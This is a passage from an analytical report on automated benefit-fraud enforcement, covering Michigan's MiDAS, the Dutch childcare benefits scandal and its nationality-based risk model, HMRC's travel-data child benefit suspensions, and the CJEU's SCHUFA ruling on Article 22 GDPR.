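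In its reply to state auditors, *Performance Audit Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency blamed the surge in claims, changing federal rules and an outdated computer system. It had moved all its fraud investigators to other work in March 2020. From 5 April to 19 May, a programming error also let first payments go out before its screening software had checked the claims. More than 99 per cent of the imposter fraud took place in the first 90 days of the pandemic.

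Averaging wages would have done little to reduce these losses. Employers' quarterly reports arrive after the agency has paid, and a demand based on them would go to the person whose identity the imposter had stolen. Checking identity before payment would have stopped more of the fraud. Mistakes in these checks also do much less harm to honest claimants, although a delayed payment can still be serious for someone with no income.

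By December 2023 the agency had recovered $90.6 million, and its work with law enforcement had led to charges against 162 people. Its staff had opened 30,938 investigations so far that year, up from 4,506 in 2018. The 2018 cases had produced only $36,756 in fraud penalties, about a fifth of what MiDAS had charged the 22 people in the auditors' sample.

The agency chose Deloitte in November 2022 to replace MiDAS with a system called uFACTS, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023). The contract was worth $78 million, and the agency's director, Julia Dale, expected the work to take two years once the state had finalised the contract in 2023. At the end of 2023 staff were still designing uFACTS, and MiDAS was still processing claims, though it no longer made automatic findings of fraud. The state auditors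 had warned that any replacement would have the same deficiencies unless the agency built in enough human checks.

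## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: from suspicion to full repayment

In Michigan, a computer system could issue a fraud finding without anyone reviewing the case. In the Netherlands, software selected some of the files that officials checked, and the officials then applied rules under which a small mistake could cost a family a whole year's childcare benefit. The software used foreign nationality as a risk factor, but officials also identified parents for checks in other ways. For years, the country's highest administrative court upheld the demands for full repayment.

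### An advance that parents had to justify afterwards

Since 2005 the Dutch state has reimbursed part of what working or studying parents pay a registered childcare provider. Families on the lowest incomes get back up to 96 per cent of the cost, and those on high incomes get back 33.3 per cent, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Toeslagen, the benefits division of the tax authority, ran the scheme.

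Parents apply on the basis of the childcare and income they expect. Toeslagen had to start paying within eight weeks, before it could check much. Every payment is provisional until Toeslagen works out the final amount after the end of the year. It then asks for any surplus back, so a parent who earned more than expected has been overpaid without having done anything wrong. A parent has to be able to show that she was entitled to money she has already spent on childcare.

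The design also made cheating easy. One criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. Toeslagen had been focusing more on fraud since 2011, partly because of political choices, and the Bulgarian case strengthened that focus.

### What the risk score decided

Toeslagen began using its "risk classification model" in 2013. The most detailed account of it is *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report completed in July 2020 by the Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Staff trained the self-learning model on examples of correct and incorrect applications and kept adding new ones. It compared applications on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare.

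Training produced a scorecard that gave each indicator a number of points. Every month the model used the scorecard to give each new application, and each change to an existing one, a risk score between 0 and 1. The more an application resembled the incorrect examples, the higher it scored. No single indicator was enough for a high score.

An employee told the regulator that the 100 applications with the highest scores went to staff for a manual check. Toeslagen gave a different account in writing, saying that staff in principle checked everything above 0.8 and then the highest scores below it. Applications that the model didn't select went through automatically, unless another check had picked them out.

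The score was therefore a way of allocating staff time. It predicted whether an application contained an error, honest or not, but did not determine whether a parent was entitled to the benefit, how much they had to repay or whether they had lied.

Toeslagen could still hold back its decision on a selected claim, which delayed payment of the new amount, and it usually asked the parent for documents. Once an employee had approved the claim, Toeslagen paid the arrears. Amnesty International says that selection immediately suspended payments, while the tax authority told the regulator that selection could lead to a delay. Even a temporary delay is serious for a family that has to pay a nursery every month.

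The human reviewers could not see which indicators had produced the score. If the model had picked out a family because it lived far from the nursery, the reviewer did not know to check the distance. Reviewers therefore had good reason to request the whole file rather than ask about one detail. Under the rules Toeslagen then applied, the more documents a parent had to produce, the greater the chance that one defect would cost them the whole allowance.

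### Nationality as an indicator

One of the indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The model counted people with Dutch and another nationality as Dutch and did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. According to the director of Toeslagen, not being Dutch raised the score but could not produce a high score on its own. In the May 2018 scorecard, the two possible answers to this indicator differed by nine points.

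Nationality has some bearing on entitlement because foreign parents qualify only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, which for most EU citizens means registering with a municipality. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence or registration. It used "not Dutch" as a proxy, although most foreign parents who met the conditions had the same right to the benefit as Dutch parents.

The finance minister later explained that the indicator came from the findings of earlier checks. Those findings covered only people officials had chosen to check, so a pattern in them may partly reflect those choices.

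The regulator found documents showing that the indicator was in use from March 2016 to October 2018, while the tax authority said it had been in use since 2013. Toeslagen removed it because training showed that it no longer helped predict errors. The regulator concluded that using the indicator had been unnecessary, because a less intrusive method was available, and discriminatory, because nothing justified treating the two groups differently.

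In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it didn't use nationality to select parents for extra checks and held no data on Dutch parents' second nationalities. In April 2019 the director of Toeslagen admitted that these statements had been wrong or incomplete. In January 2020 the payment system still listed a second nationality for 110,000 Dutch citizens, including 3,400 who had applied for childcare benefit.

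### Suspecting every parent who used the same provider

A separate team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), was set up in 2013 to look for organised fraud. It investigated people suspected of arranging false claims for others, often the owners of childcare businesses. Its cases began with tips from the police, municipal health services or other parts of the tax authority. A tip might be that childminders were recording hours that didn't add up, or that several people's accounts had been accessed from one internet address in quick succession.

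These cases began with a tip, not a risk score. Staff then listed the parents connected with the provider and requested data about them, including their nationalities, which they summarised in a table. Occasionally they also looked up the parents' risk scores to see whether many were high. Because those scores already included the nationality indicator, nationality could count against a group twice in such cases. In two investigations, Toeslagen requested the details of every applicant of a particular nationality.

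The best-known case, CAF 11, concerned a childminding agency in Eindhoven. In 2014, before examining their individual claims, Toeslagen stopped paying parents who used the agency and then told them to prove that they were entitled. Officials called this a "soft stop". In 2017 the National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 families and found it disproportionately harsh.

In group investigations, officials reportedly assumed that about 80 per cent of the parents were fraudulent and 20 per cent were innocent. This "80/20" assumption became widely known through the parliamentary inquiry of 2020. Even if this rule of thumb had been exactly right for the Ombudsman's 232 families, about 46 of them would have been innocent, and officials could not have used it to tell which ones.

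The tips were also weak evidence about the parents. If a childminder recorded false hours or an agency left its contracts incomplete, the parents might have been accomplices, but they might just as well have known nothing about it or been cheated themselves. Toeslagen treated them all the same way, withdrawing their payments and requiring them to produce evidence.

In November 2019, a government advisory committee chaired by Piet Hein Donner, a former minister, found "institutional bias" in the handling of CAF 11. By the regulator's account, the committee concluded that Toeslagen had deliberately sought the limits of enforcement and crossed them. Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at Toeslagen, had recommended compensating the CAF 11 parents in March 2017, but her superiors did not act on her advice. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of compensating them.

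### "All or nothing"

The same strict rule applied to parents however they had come to Toeslagen's attention. They had to show that they had a proper contract with the provider and had paid the full cost, including the share that the benefit didn't cover. Officials and judges read the law to mean that a parent who couldn't show this had no right to any benefit for that year. They also took a provision that a person owes the amount to be recovered "in full" to mean that Toeslagen couldn't reduce it.

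Amnesty International reports that parents could be made to repay their entire childcare benefit because of a missing signature on the contract, or because they had paid their own share late or incompletely. For example, two hypothetical families each have childcare costs of €15,000 a year and have paid €200 less than their own share. If the benefit covers 96 per cent of one family's costs and a third of the other's, the first would have to repay €14,400 and the second €5,000.

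| | Low-income family | High-income family |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit paid in advance | €14,400 | €5,000 |
| Parents' own share | €600 | €10,000 |
| Amount the parents paid | €400 | €9,800 |
| Repayment under "all or nothing" | €14,400 | €5,000 |
| Repayment if the benefit follows the costs actually paid | €192 | €67 |

Under a proportional calculation, the low-income family would receive 96 per cent of the €14,800 it can show it paid, which is €14,208. It would therefore repay €192 of its advance. The "all or nothing" approach makes the repayment 75 times larger. It also makes the poorer family repay almost three times as much as the richer one for the same shortfall, because the poorer family received more help.

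In the example, the family had spent the €14,400 on childcare, and nobody disputes that the children attended. The family therefore has to repay it from an income low enough to qualify for the highest rate of benefit.

The Dutch case differs from Robodebt and MiDAS, where the usual complaint was that the agency's facts were wrong. Toeslagen could be right that €200 was missing and still demand a sum far out of proportion to the mistake. The number of false flags matters less in such a system, because even a correct flag can lead to an unjust demand. The strict rule may also have made the model look better than it was, since a stricter rule means more applications count as incorrect when checked.

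### How parents came to carry the burden of proof

Under Robodebt, officials shifted the burden of proof to recipients although the legislation left it with the department. Toeslagen had a much stronger legal basis for placing the burden on parents. Under Dutch law, parents claiming the benefit had to supply the information needed to establish their entitlement, much as British claimants must show that they meet the basic conditions. Since the payments were only advances, Toeslagen could argue that it wasn't taking anything away from parents who failed to supply it.

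Toeslagen's use of this power is harder to defend. According to Amnesty International, when parents asked which information was wrong or which document was missing, the agency often didn't answer and refused to explain its decisions. Under Lady Hale's approach in *Kerr*, this would have counted against the agency, because it knew which questions mattered and hadn't asked them. A parent who receives only a general demand for evidence can send a year's bank statements and still lose because of a missing signature that nobody mentioned.

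Parents also depended on the childcare provider for some of the evidence, because it drew up the contract, recorded the hours and issued the annual statement. If Toeslagen suspected the provider of fraud, it had reason to distrust those documents, and the parents had few others.

The tax authority also had a financial reason to demand high repayments from the people the model selected, however small their errors. Amnesty International, drawing on the 2020 parliamentary inquiry, reports that the authority had to recover enough money to show that its new fraud detection methods paid for themselves.

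### The highest administrative court upholds the rule, then abandons it

Parents could appeal to a district court and then to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for most disputes with the government. For years the Division held that the law required "all or nothing" and did not allow Toeslagen to weigh the consequences for the parent. District judges generally followed the Division. Dutch parents were worse off in this respect than Australians with averaged debts, many of whom won when they reached a tribunal.

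There was an argument for the court's approach, since the legislation contained the words "in full", the government defended the strict reading, and judges are reluctant to rewrite a benefits scheme because its results are harsh. But the provision on full repayment only required people to repay the whole of what Toeslagen recovered. It did not specify how much benefit someone was entitled to after paying most of the childcare costs. The court interpreted both points strictly, and each interpretation made the other more severe.

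On 23 October 2019 the court changed its approach in two rulings, citing the serious financial consequences that the earlier approach had for parents. Parents who could show that they had paid part of their childcare costs became entitled to a proportionate share of the benefit. Toeslagen also had to weigh the parent's interests before recovering money, and could reduce the amount. In the example above, the low-income family's debt would fall from €14,400 to €192.

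Parliament had not amended the relevant provisions before these rulings. The court reached the opposite result from the same text, so it is difficult to argue that the text had always required the earlier one. Legislators added their own protections against harsh outcomes in 2020.

The Council of State accepted in a November 2021 report that it had kept to the strict approach for too long and had failed to give parents the legal protection they needed. Bart Jan van Ettekoven, president of its Administrative Jurisdiction Division, apologised. The district courts published a critical review of their own rulings the same year.

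### The label of intent or gross negligence

Parents who had to repay large sums could normally ask to pay in instalments. Toeslagen refused this to anyone it had labelled as acting with "intent or gross negligence", so the whole debt was due immediately, although the label did not change the amount owed. A family that could have paid €200 a month might lose its home because it could not pay €14,400 at once.

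According to Amnesty International, again citing the 2020 parliamentary report, officials applied the label by default and without verification to parents they had already marked as fraudsters who had also received more than €10,000 in benefits in a year or had to repay more than €3,000. These criteria are narrower than in the popular version, in which every debt above €3,000 brought the label. But Amnesty also says that officials used the €3,000 threshold purely to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster, which suggests that the size of the debt largely determined who got the label.

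The amount someone owes is very poor evidence of intent. Under "all or nothing", a large debt could result from a trivial mistake by a family with a large benefit just as well as from a lie. Parents with several children in childcare could easily receive more than €10,000 a year. Both families in the example would have exceeded the €3,000 threshold because of the same missing €200, but neither would have come close under the proportional method. Officials then treated the debts that the strict rule had inflated as a sign of bad faith.

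The government now accepts that Toeslagen wrongly gave parents this label. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from Palmen to the lower house of parliament, describes a group of parents whose only grievance is the label. She writes that the repayment demands in their cases were in principle correct, and that the mistake was refusing them a payment plan. As with many of Michigan's reversed findings, a person could have been overpaid and still be wrongly accused.

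### The fines and the blacklist

The privacy regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million in the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). It identified three violations:

- keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities without needing them, from at least January 2016 to June 2020;
- using nationality in the risk model, from at least March 2016 to October 2018;
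- using nationality in the search for organised fraud, from at least January 2016 to February 2019.

The minister did not dispute the facts and admitted the violations. He accepted that foreign applicants had been more likely to have their claims checked by hand and said that this should never have happened. The regulator had also set out to examine the EU rule on automated decisions, but the fine concerned the unlawful and unfair use of personal data. The fine therefore establishes that Toeslagen discriminated when it chose whom to check, but not how many parents had to repay money as a result.

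The regulator imposed a larger fine, €3.7 million, in April 2022 over a different system. The Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV) was a list on which tax officials across the organisation recorded suspicions of fraud. It named more than 270,000 people, most of whom didn't know they were on it. The tax authority took it offline in early 2020. The regulator found that staff had instructions to judge the risk of fraud partly by people's nationality and appearance.

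An entry on the blacklist was not a finding of fact and could rest on a suspicion that nobody had investigated, but officials consulted the list when they decided how to treat people, for example when someone asked for a payment plan. People can't answer a suspicion they don't know about, and an entry could stay on the list for years. In this respect the blacklist was more like the intent label than the risk score, which Toeslagen recalculated for each application.

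### Two parliamentary inquiries and a resignation

A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public in November 2020 and published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") on 17 December. It concluded that the handling of childcare benefit had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee criticised the tax authority and successive ministers. It also criticised Parliament for passing legislation that left no room for individual circumstances, and the administrative courts for failing to protect parents.

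Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. It stayed on as a caretaker, and Rutte formed another government a year later.

A second, broader parliamentary inquiry examined several decades of Dutch policy on benefit fraud. Its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), found that the legislature, the government and the courts had all failed, and warned that the same could happen again. Neither inquiry treated the risk model as the main cause.

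### Who counts as a victim

The government pays at least €30,000 to every parent it recognises as a victim. More than 69,000 parents applied, and by the end of 2025 the agency that handles compensation had assessed almost all of them. It had recognised 43,753, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of official answers to MPs' questions. The recognised parents received €40,400 on average. About 60 per cent got exactly €30,000, so the rest must have received an average of roughly €56,000.

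These payments came to just over €1.7 billion. The whole operation, including help with debts, support for children and administration, had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025. The government has budgeted €11.3 billion in total.

The agency initially turned down about a third of the parents it later recognised, 14,805 in all. Courts ordered it 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines.

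Some 19,000 parents had asked for further compensation by March 2026, and the agency had settled about 3,300 of these claims. Most can choose a standard offer, an estimate for which officials assume that the wrongful repayment demand caused the problems the family had at the time. Parents who think the offer is too low can ask for an individual calculation, but then they must make the causal link plausible themselves and can't go back to the standard offer. Palmen expects that many would receive less this way.

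The Dutch government wants to make a proposal to every eligible parent by the end of 2027. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported in September that the main foundation handling the claims was settling about 300 a month but needed to settle at least 675. In an October letter, published as 1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026), Palmen told Parliament that the target was at risk.

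The state may also owe more to the victims' children. According to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a set of questions from three MPs, a court in The Hague held the state liable on 25 November 2026 for harm suffered by the children of one recognised parent.

The figure of 43,753 is not an error rate, because parents came forward themselves, the government chose generous criteria, and nobody has reassessed a random sample of the original decisions. It may also be too high. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which spoke to seven people closely involved in the assessments. They said that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, nearly half of the total, and that senior officials and politicians had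 ignored internal warnings.

The finance ministry didn't expressly deny this. It replied that it couldn't draw a well-founded conclusion about the number without reassessing every file, and that it doesn't plan to do so or to reclaim any money. That is a fair answer to an estimate based on the judgement of seven insiders, and far more careful than Toeslagen was with the parents in CAF 11, whose payments it stopped before looking at their files.

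### How much of this the algorithm explains

Amnesty International, whose report did much to draw attention to the algorithm, calls it a "small but important" part of the scandal and doesn't claim that it caused all the harm. International accounts are often less careful and present the affair as an algorithm falsely accusing tens of thousands of parents of fraud.

If staff checked 100 selected applications a month, the model selected 1,200 a year, or about one for every 500 of the roughly 583,000 households receiving the benefit. From 2013 until the court changed course in October 2019, the total would be about 8,000 applications, some of which will have been correct. It would be higher if staff regularly checked everything above 0.8. Even then, the model would not account for every case, because the benefit had existed for eight years before the model did and the CAF investigations started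 from tips.

The Dutch journalist Jesse Frederik argued in a 2021 book that the main cause was the law itself and the politicians who wanted it strict. On this view, most of the victims were ordinary parents who couldn't account for part of their costs at the annual settlement, and they were never targets of a fraud investigation. This explanation fits the size of the affair better than the algorithm does. It also explains why so many officials and judges took part without believing they were doing anything improper, since they were applying the law as the highest court had interpreted it.

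Frederik's explanation has limits. The law did not require Toeslagen to stop a whole group's payments before examining anyone's claim, withhold its reasons, infer intent from the size of a debt, or use nationality. Officials chose these methods, and Palmen's advice shows that at least one lawyer in the organisation saw at the time what was wrong with CAF 11.

The model mattered most in influencing who came under scrutiny. A Dutch family and a foreign family with the same untidy paperwork faced the same rule, but the foreign family was more likely to be checked. A harsh rule that officials enforce selectively does more damage to the people they select, and the model made part of that selection discriminatory and impossible to explain, even for the employees who used it.

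The selection would have done far less harm if the court had adopted the proportional method ten years earlier. Parents selected because of their nationality would still have suffered discrimination, delays and demands for documents, but a missing €200 would have cost them at most €200. Drawing the same number of files at random would not have prevented the full repayments, because each selected parent with a small shortfall would still have lost the whole benefit. Toeslagen removed nationality from the model in October 2018, but for another year a parent whose file the model selected could still lose the whole benefit over an unpaid bill.

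## Britain's child benefit checks: travel records taken as a sign of emigration

Between August and October 2025, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, stopped child benefit for 23,794 families because travel records suggested that they had left the country and not returned. Like the Dutch officials in the CAF 11 case, it stopped the payments before asking for evidence. By July 2026, staff had confirmed that about 14,400 of the families were eligible, according to a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive (Marks, 2026). HMRC paid them what it had withheld, so the lasting losses were much smaller than in the Netherlands.

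### How a holiday could look like emigration

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, at £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further one. Parents must normally live in the UK to qualify, but HMRC may have no contact with them between the first claim and the child's sixteenth birthday, so it can go on paying them for years after they emigrate.

In 2023 HMRC agreed to share data with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Under the *Data Usage Agreement*, HMRC sends claimants' names, dates of birth, addresses and National Insurance numbers. The Home Office compares them with its travel records and reports anyone who seems to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more, with the dates and destination. The agreement's stated purpose is to find "cases of suspected fraud".

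The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the government's auditors, explains that airlines and other carriers must send the Home Office passengers' details before departure, so the records include people who never boarded. The Home Office doesn't collect border control data on people leaving, and the systems it uses to share data don't include its data on people arriving. Until late 2025 the matching covered only flights.

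To conclude from these records that a family had emigrated, HMRC had to assume four things:

1. The parent took the outward flight. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'*, from the news site that first exposed the errors, describes a woman who never went to Norway because the wedding there fell through, another who was in intensive care with sepsis, and a third whose child had a seizure at the departure gate.
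2. The parent didn't return by a route missing from the records. Families in Northern Ireland could fly out of Belfast, land in Dublin on the way back and cross the land border. Others came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel.
3. The records belonged to the parent. HMRC told Tina Pearson, a single parent in east Yorkshire who has no passport, that she had moved to Spain.
4. A long absence meant that the family no longer lived in the UK. Some parents abroad remain entitled, such as government employees posted overseas, and others had long since come home.

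The travel records could omit even an ordinary return flight. Simon Pilbrow and his family flew from Heathrow to Vienna for five days in 2023 and flew back to Heathrow. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reports that HMRC later wrote to say it had no record of his return and had stopped his payments.

HMRC treated a missing return record as a sign that a parent was still abroad. This works well only if nearly every return is recorded. If 1 per cent of parents had emigrated and the records wrongly showed no return for 1 per cent of the others, about half of the parents flagged would still live in the UK. The Home Office had told HMRC that its data couldn't establish where someone lived and was only a starting point for enquiries.

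### What the pilot measured

HMRC tested the matching between March and December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office reported 4,262 of them as absent. HMRC removed 79 for reasons such as a death or a government posting abroad. Experienced staff then looked for signs of continuing work in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax. They cleared another 527 people this way without contacting them. HMRC stopped payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them for evidence.

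HMRC found 2,245 of the claimants it checked ineligible, or 61 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in its other child benefit checks. The auditors estimated the savings at about £15 million, while HMRC told Parliament they were £17 million. HMRC forecast savings of £366 million over five years and decided to expand the programme.

The pilot had revealed much of the problem, because HMRC had stopped the benefit of 1,411 families who were entitled to it. But the pilot's performance measures covered suspected fraud, losses prevented and the share of claims found to be wrong. It had no targets for limiting the number of eligible families who lost payments or for restoring those payments quickly, so it counted as a success even though 39 per cent of the people it stopped paying were entitled to the benefit.

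The sample was also too small to show every weakness. If Northern Ireland had made up about 3.5 per cent of the pilot, as it did of the later rollout, only around 125 families there would have lost payments, spread over nine months.

### Three changes before the rollout

HMRC changed the process between testing it and launching it in August 2025. At a workshop in May, staff moved the PAYE check from the start of the process to the end. The experienced officers HMRC had planned to use weren't available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. According to an answer on Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* page, the government first told MPs that the check was "inadvertently omitted". On 19 November, Treasury minister Tomlinson (2025) wrote instead in *Child Benefit* that HMRC had left it out "in order to streamline the process".

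HMRC also introduced a 14-page form with more than 70 questions for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area, which covers the EU and three neighbouring countries. Some people who move there keep their right to British child benefit, and officials wanted enough information to identify them. HMRC did not test the form before sending it to these travellers, who probably made up most of the families.

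The remaining change, which nobody had planned, was that the Home Office searched five years of travel instead of 12 months. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. As a result, some parents lost current payments because of an old trip, and others because of an absence that ended before the child was born.

The auditors compared the outcomes of the two stages as they stood in April 2026.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
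|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the PAYE check | 527, before payments stopped | 5,327, after payments stopped |
| Payments stopped | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Found eligible in other ways | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 |

The missing PAYE check, the focus of most explanations of what went wrong, accounts for only 5,327 of the 14,156 families whose payments were wrongly stopped. If HMRC had run the check first, it would still have stopped payments to 18,467 families, almost half of whom were eligible. The check can't help parents who are self-employed or don't work. HMRC's larger mistake was to stop payments before asking the families.

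### What a family had to prove

HMRC wrote to parents to say that it had stopped their benefit and that they had a month to show that the family lived in the UK. It asked for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary of medical records from the family doctor. Parents who had never travelled, or who had driven home from Dublin, had no return ticket to send. Parents who didn't reply lost their entitlement. Anyone who disagreed with the decision could ask HMRC to reconsider it and then appeal.

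HMRC said the law gave it discretion to suspend payments when there appeared to be a question about entitlement. In practice, families had to disprove a suspicion that HMRC had not established as fact, and they went without the money while they did so. Much of the evidence was already in HMRC's own tax records. In *Kerr*, the House of Lords had ruled against a department that failed to look up information it could easily have found. HMRC began the retrospective PAYE check at the end of October, using temporary staff it had trained to do a simplified version, and by mid-November it had restored 5,327 payments.

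Not replying to the letter was better evidence here than under Robodebt, where officials wrote to former claimants about wages from years before. A parent who still lives in the UK will usually notice when a regular payment stops, whereas one who has emigrated may never see the letter. But not replying didn't prove that a parent had emigrated. Pearson thought the letter was a scam and ignored it until the money failed to arrive.

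HMRC counted people as ineligible if they never replied, and its published totals don't show how many people this was. In Marks's figures, the number of ineligible families rose from 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February, after HMRC had extended the deadline for replies. This suggests that many of these families hadn't replied. The number fell to 9,300 by July as some families asked HMRC to reconsider and proved they were eligible.

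Unlike Michigan's agency, HMRC didn't decide that these people had lied. Its total for ineligible claims includes claims by parents who had forgotten to report a move.

### Figures that kept changing

HMRC told Parliament that it had confirmed 3,673 families as eligible by 31 October, about 15 per cent. A month later it had confirmed 14,994, or 63 per cent, and The Detail reported that HMRC had found only 4.3 per cent to be fraudulent. The fraud percentage was bound to rise, because 7,781 cases were still open and ineligible claims took longer to close.

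In March 2026 HMRC corrected its figures. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of HMRC's letter to MPs, explains that staff had wrongly included cases they had assessed but never opened. They had also recorded 346 families in Northern Ireland, where the final count was 826. Of those, 744 (90 per cent) were eligible.

Across the UK, about 61 per cent of the families in closed cases turned out to be eligible. HMRC attributes the difference from the pilot to a decision in the autumn to let parents confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. Some ineligible people may have kept their benefit this way, and some eligible parents in the pilot may have lost theirs because they couldn't produce the papers.

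HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had expected from the first year. The £60 million is about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, or more than four years of benefit for one child, so the estimate evidently covers far more than the months the cases were open. If some of the people who never replied were entitled to the benefit, the true saving is lower.

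### HMRC's defence

HMRC argues that the travel data lets it question fewer than 2 per cent of claimants instead of asking all of them to reconfirm their eligibility. Before the rollout, it assessed the effect on eligible families as a "small additional administrational burden". Its reasoning supports using the data to choose which claimants to question, but not stopping payments before those claimants answer.

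A month's notice would have cost HMRC little. One month of benefit is about £117 for one child and £195 for two, so paying all 9,300 ineligible families for another month would have cost between £1.1 million and £1.8 million if each had one or two children. HMRC could have tried to recover the money.

Marks also told MPs that "no automated decisions are taken by HMRC to end entitlement", as quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). HMRC told the auditors that staff also made the decisions to suspend payments. But with the PAYE check gone, those staff had little to consider apart from the match. Human review adds little protection when the reviewer has no independent evidence, as Deanna Amato's case also showed.

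HMRC also points to the low level of complaints and compensation. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, an average of about £63. Claimants had to ask for this money and show loss or distress, so the total is a poor measure of the harm the suspensions caused. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout, almost one for each affected family.

### Auditors, Parliament and the restart

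HMRC noticed the problem in mid-October, as calls increased and newspapers began to report cases. It stopped opening new enquiries at the end of the month, apologised and gave families four more weeks to reply. The chair of the Treasury Committee, Meg Hillier, called HMRC's approach "cavalier", according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*.

HMRC's internal auditors found in December that no senior official had been responsible for the programme and that junior staff had made important decisions without a formal risk assessment. The National Audit Office reached similar conclusions in June 2026, but it praised the use of travel data as innovative. It urged HMRC not to give up on such methods, but to measure their effects on claimants as well as the savings. Marks accepted all its recommendations. The Public Accounts Committee opened a separate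 inquiry, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), which took evidence until July.

The privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, told The Detail in late 2025 that it was "considering the information provided". The campaign group Open Rights Group had wanted a formal investigation, and argued in evidence to Parliament that intervening after the harm would not prevent it from happening again.

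HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 at 50 cases a week. It now looks at PAYE records first, gives parents a month to reply before it suspends payments, and allows another month before it ends the claim. Parents need two kinds of evidence instead of four. The Home Office has added ferry and rail journeys to the travel data used in the checks, and HMRC excludes Northern Irish families who travelled to Ireland.

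By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding nearly half of those families ineligible. That share will probably rise, because ineligible cases were the last to close in the first rollout. In the other closed cases, eligible parents who replied in time kept receiving the benefit while officials checked.

Marks expects the programme to save less than the £350 million the government announced in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC proposes to return to searching a longer period of travel, but exclude absences that ended before the claim began. The Department for Work and Pensions is considering using the same records to check its own claimants.

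## The SCHUFA judgment: when a score counts as a decision in European law

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled, in a case about a refused loan, that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision, although the agency had only passed it on to a lender. The rule the court was interpreting also binds public bodies. In the European Union, they can therefore no longer rely solely on the defence HMRC gave for its child benefit checks, that staff, not software, had made the decisions.

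### Article 22 and its exceptions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed how companies and public bodies across the EU use personal data since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit or demanding repayment clearly has legal effects. Article 22 covers simple software too, so the automatic fraud findings in Michigan would have been an obvious breach if an EU agency had issued them without legal authority.

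Article 22 allows solely automated decisions in three situations: when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the person has explicitly consented, and when EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. Benefit agencies will mostly depend on legal authorisation, because a claimant has no contract with the state and consent means little from someone who needs the money. The regulation's preamble names monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which legislators may authorise such decisions.

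Such a law has to include real safeguards. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judgment on the refused loan, the court listed what it must require:

- appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures;
- measures to correct inaccuracies, minimise the risk of errors and prevent discrimination;
- the right to have a person intervene, to give one's own account and to challenge the decision.

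The processing must also follow the regulation's general principles, for example that personal data must be accurate and limited to what is necessary. The Dutch privacy regulator relied on principles of this kind when it fined the finance minister over the use of nationality.

### The refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that gives lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. It places each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as others in the group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

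The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She went to court in Wiesbaden, and the judges there asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already a decision under Article 22.

SCHUFA's argument was plausible. A score doesn't refuse anyone a loan, and according to the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, an employee of the bank made the final decision. On that view, Article 22 covered neither company, because the only automated step was calculating the score, which was not itself a decision.

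The CJEU rejected this by checking the three conditions of Article 22 against the score, not against the bank's refusal:

1. There must be a decision. The regulation doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include a calculation of someone's creditworthiness.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's calculation did.
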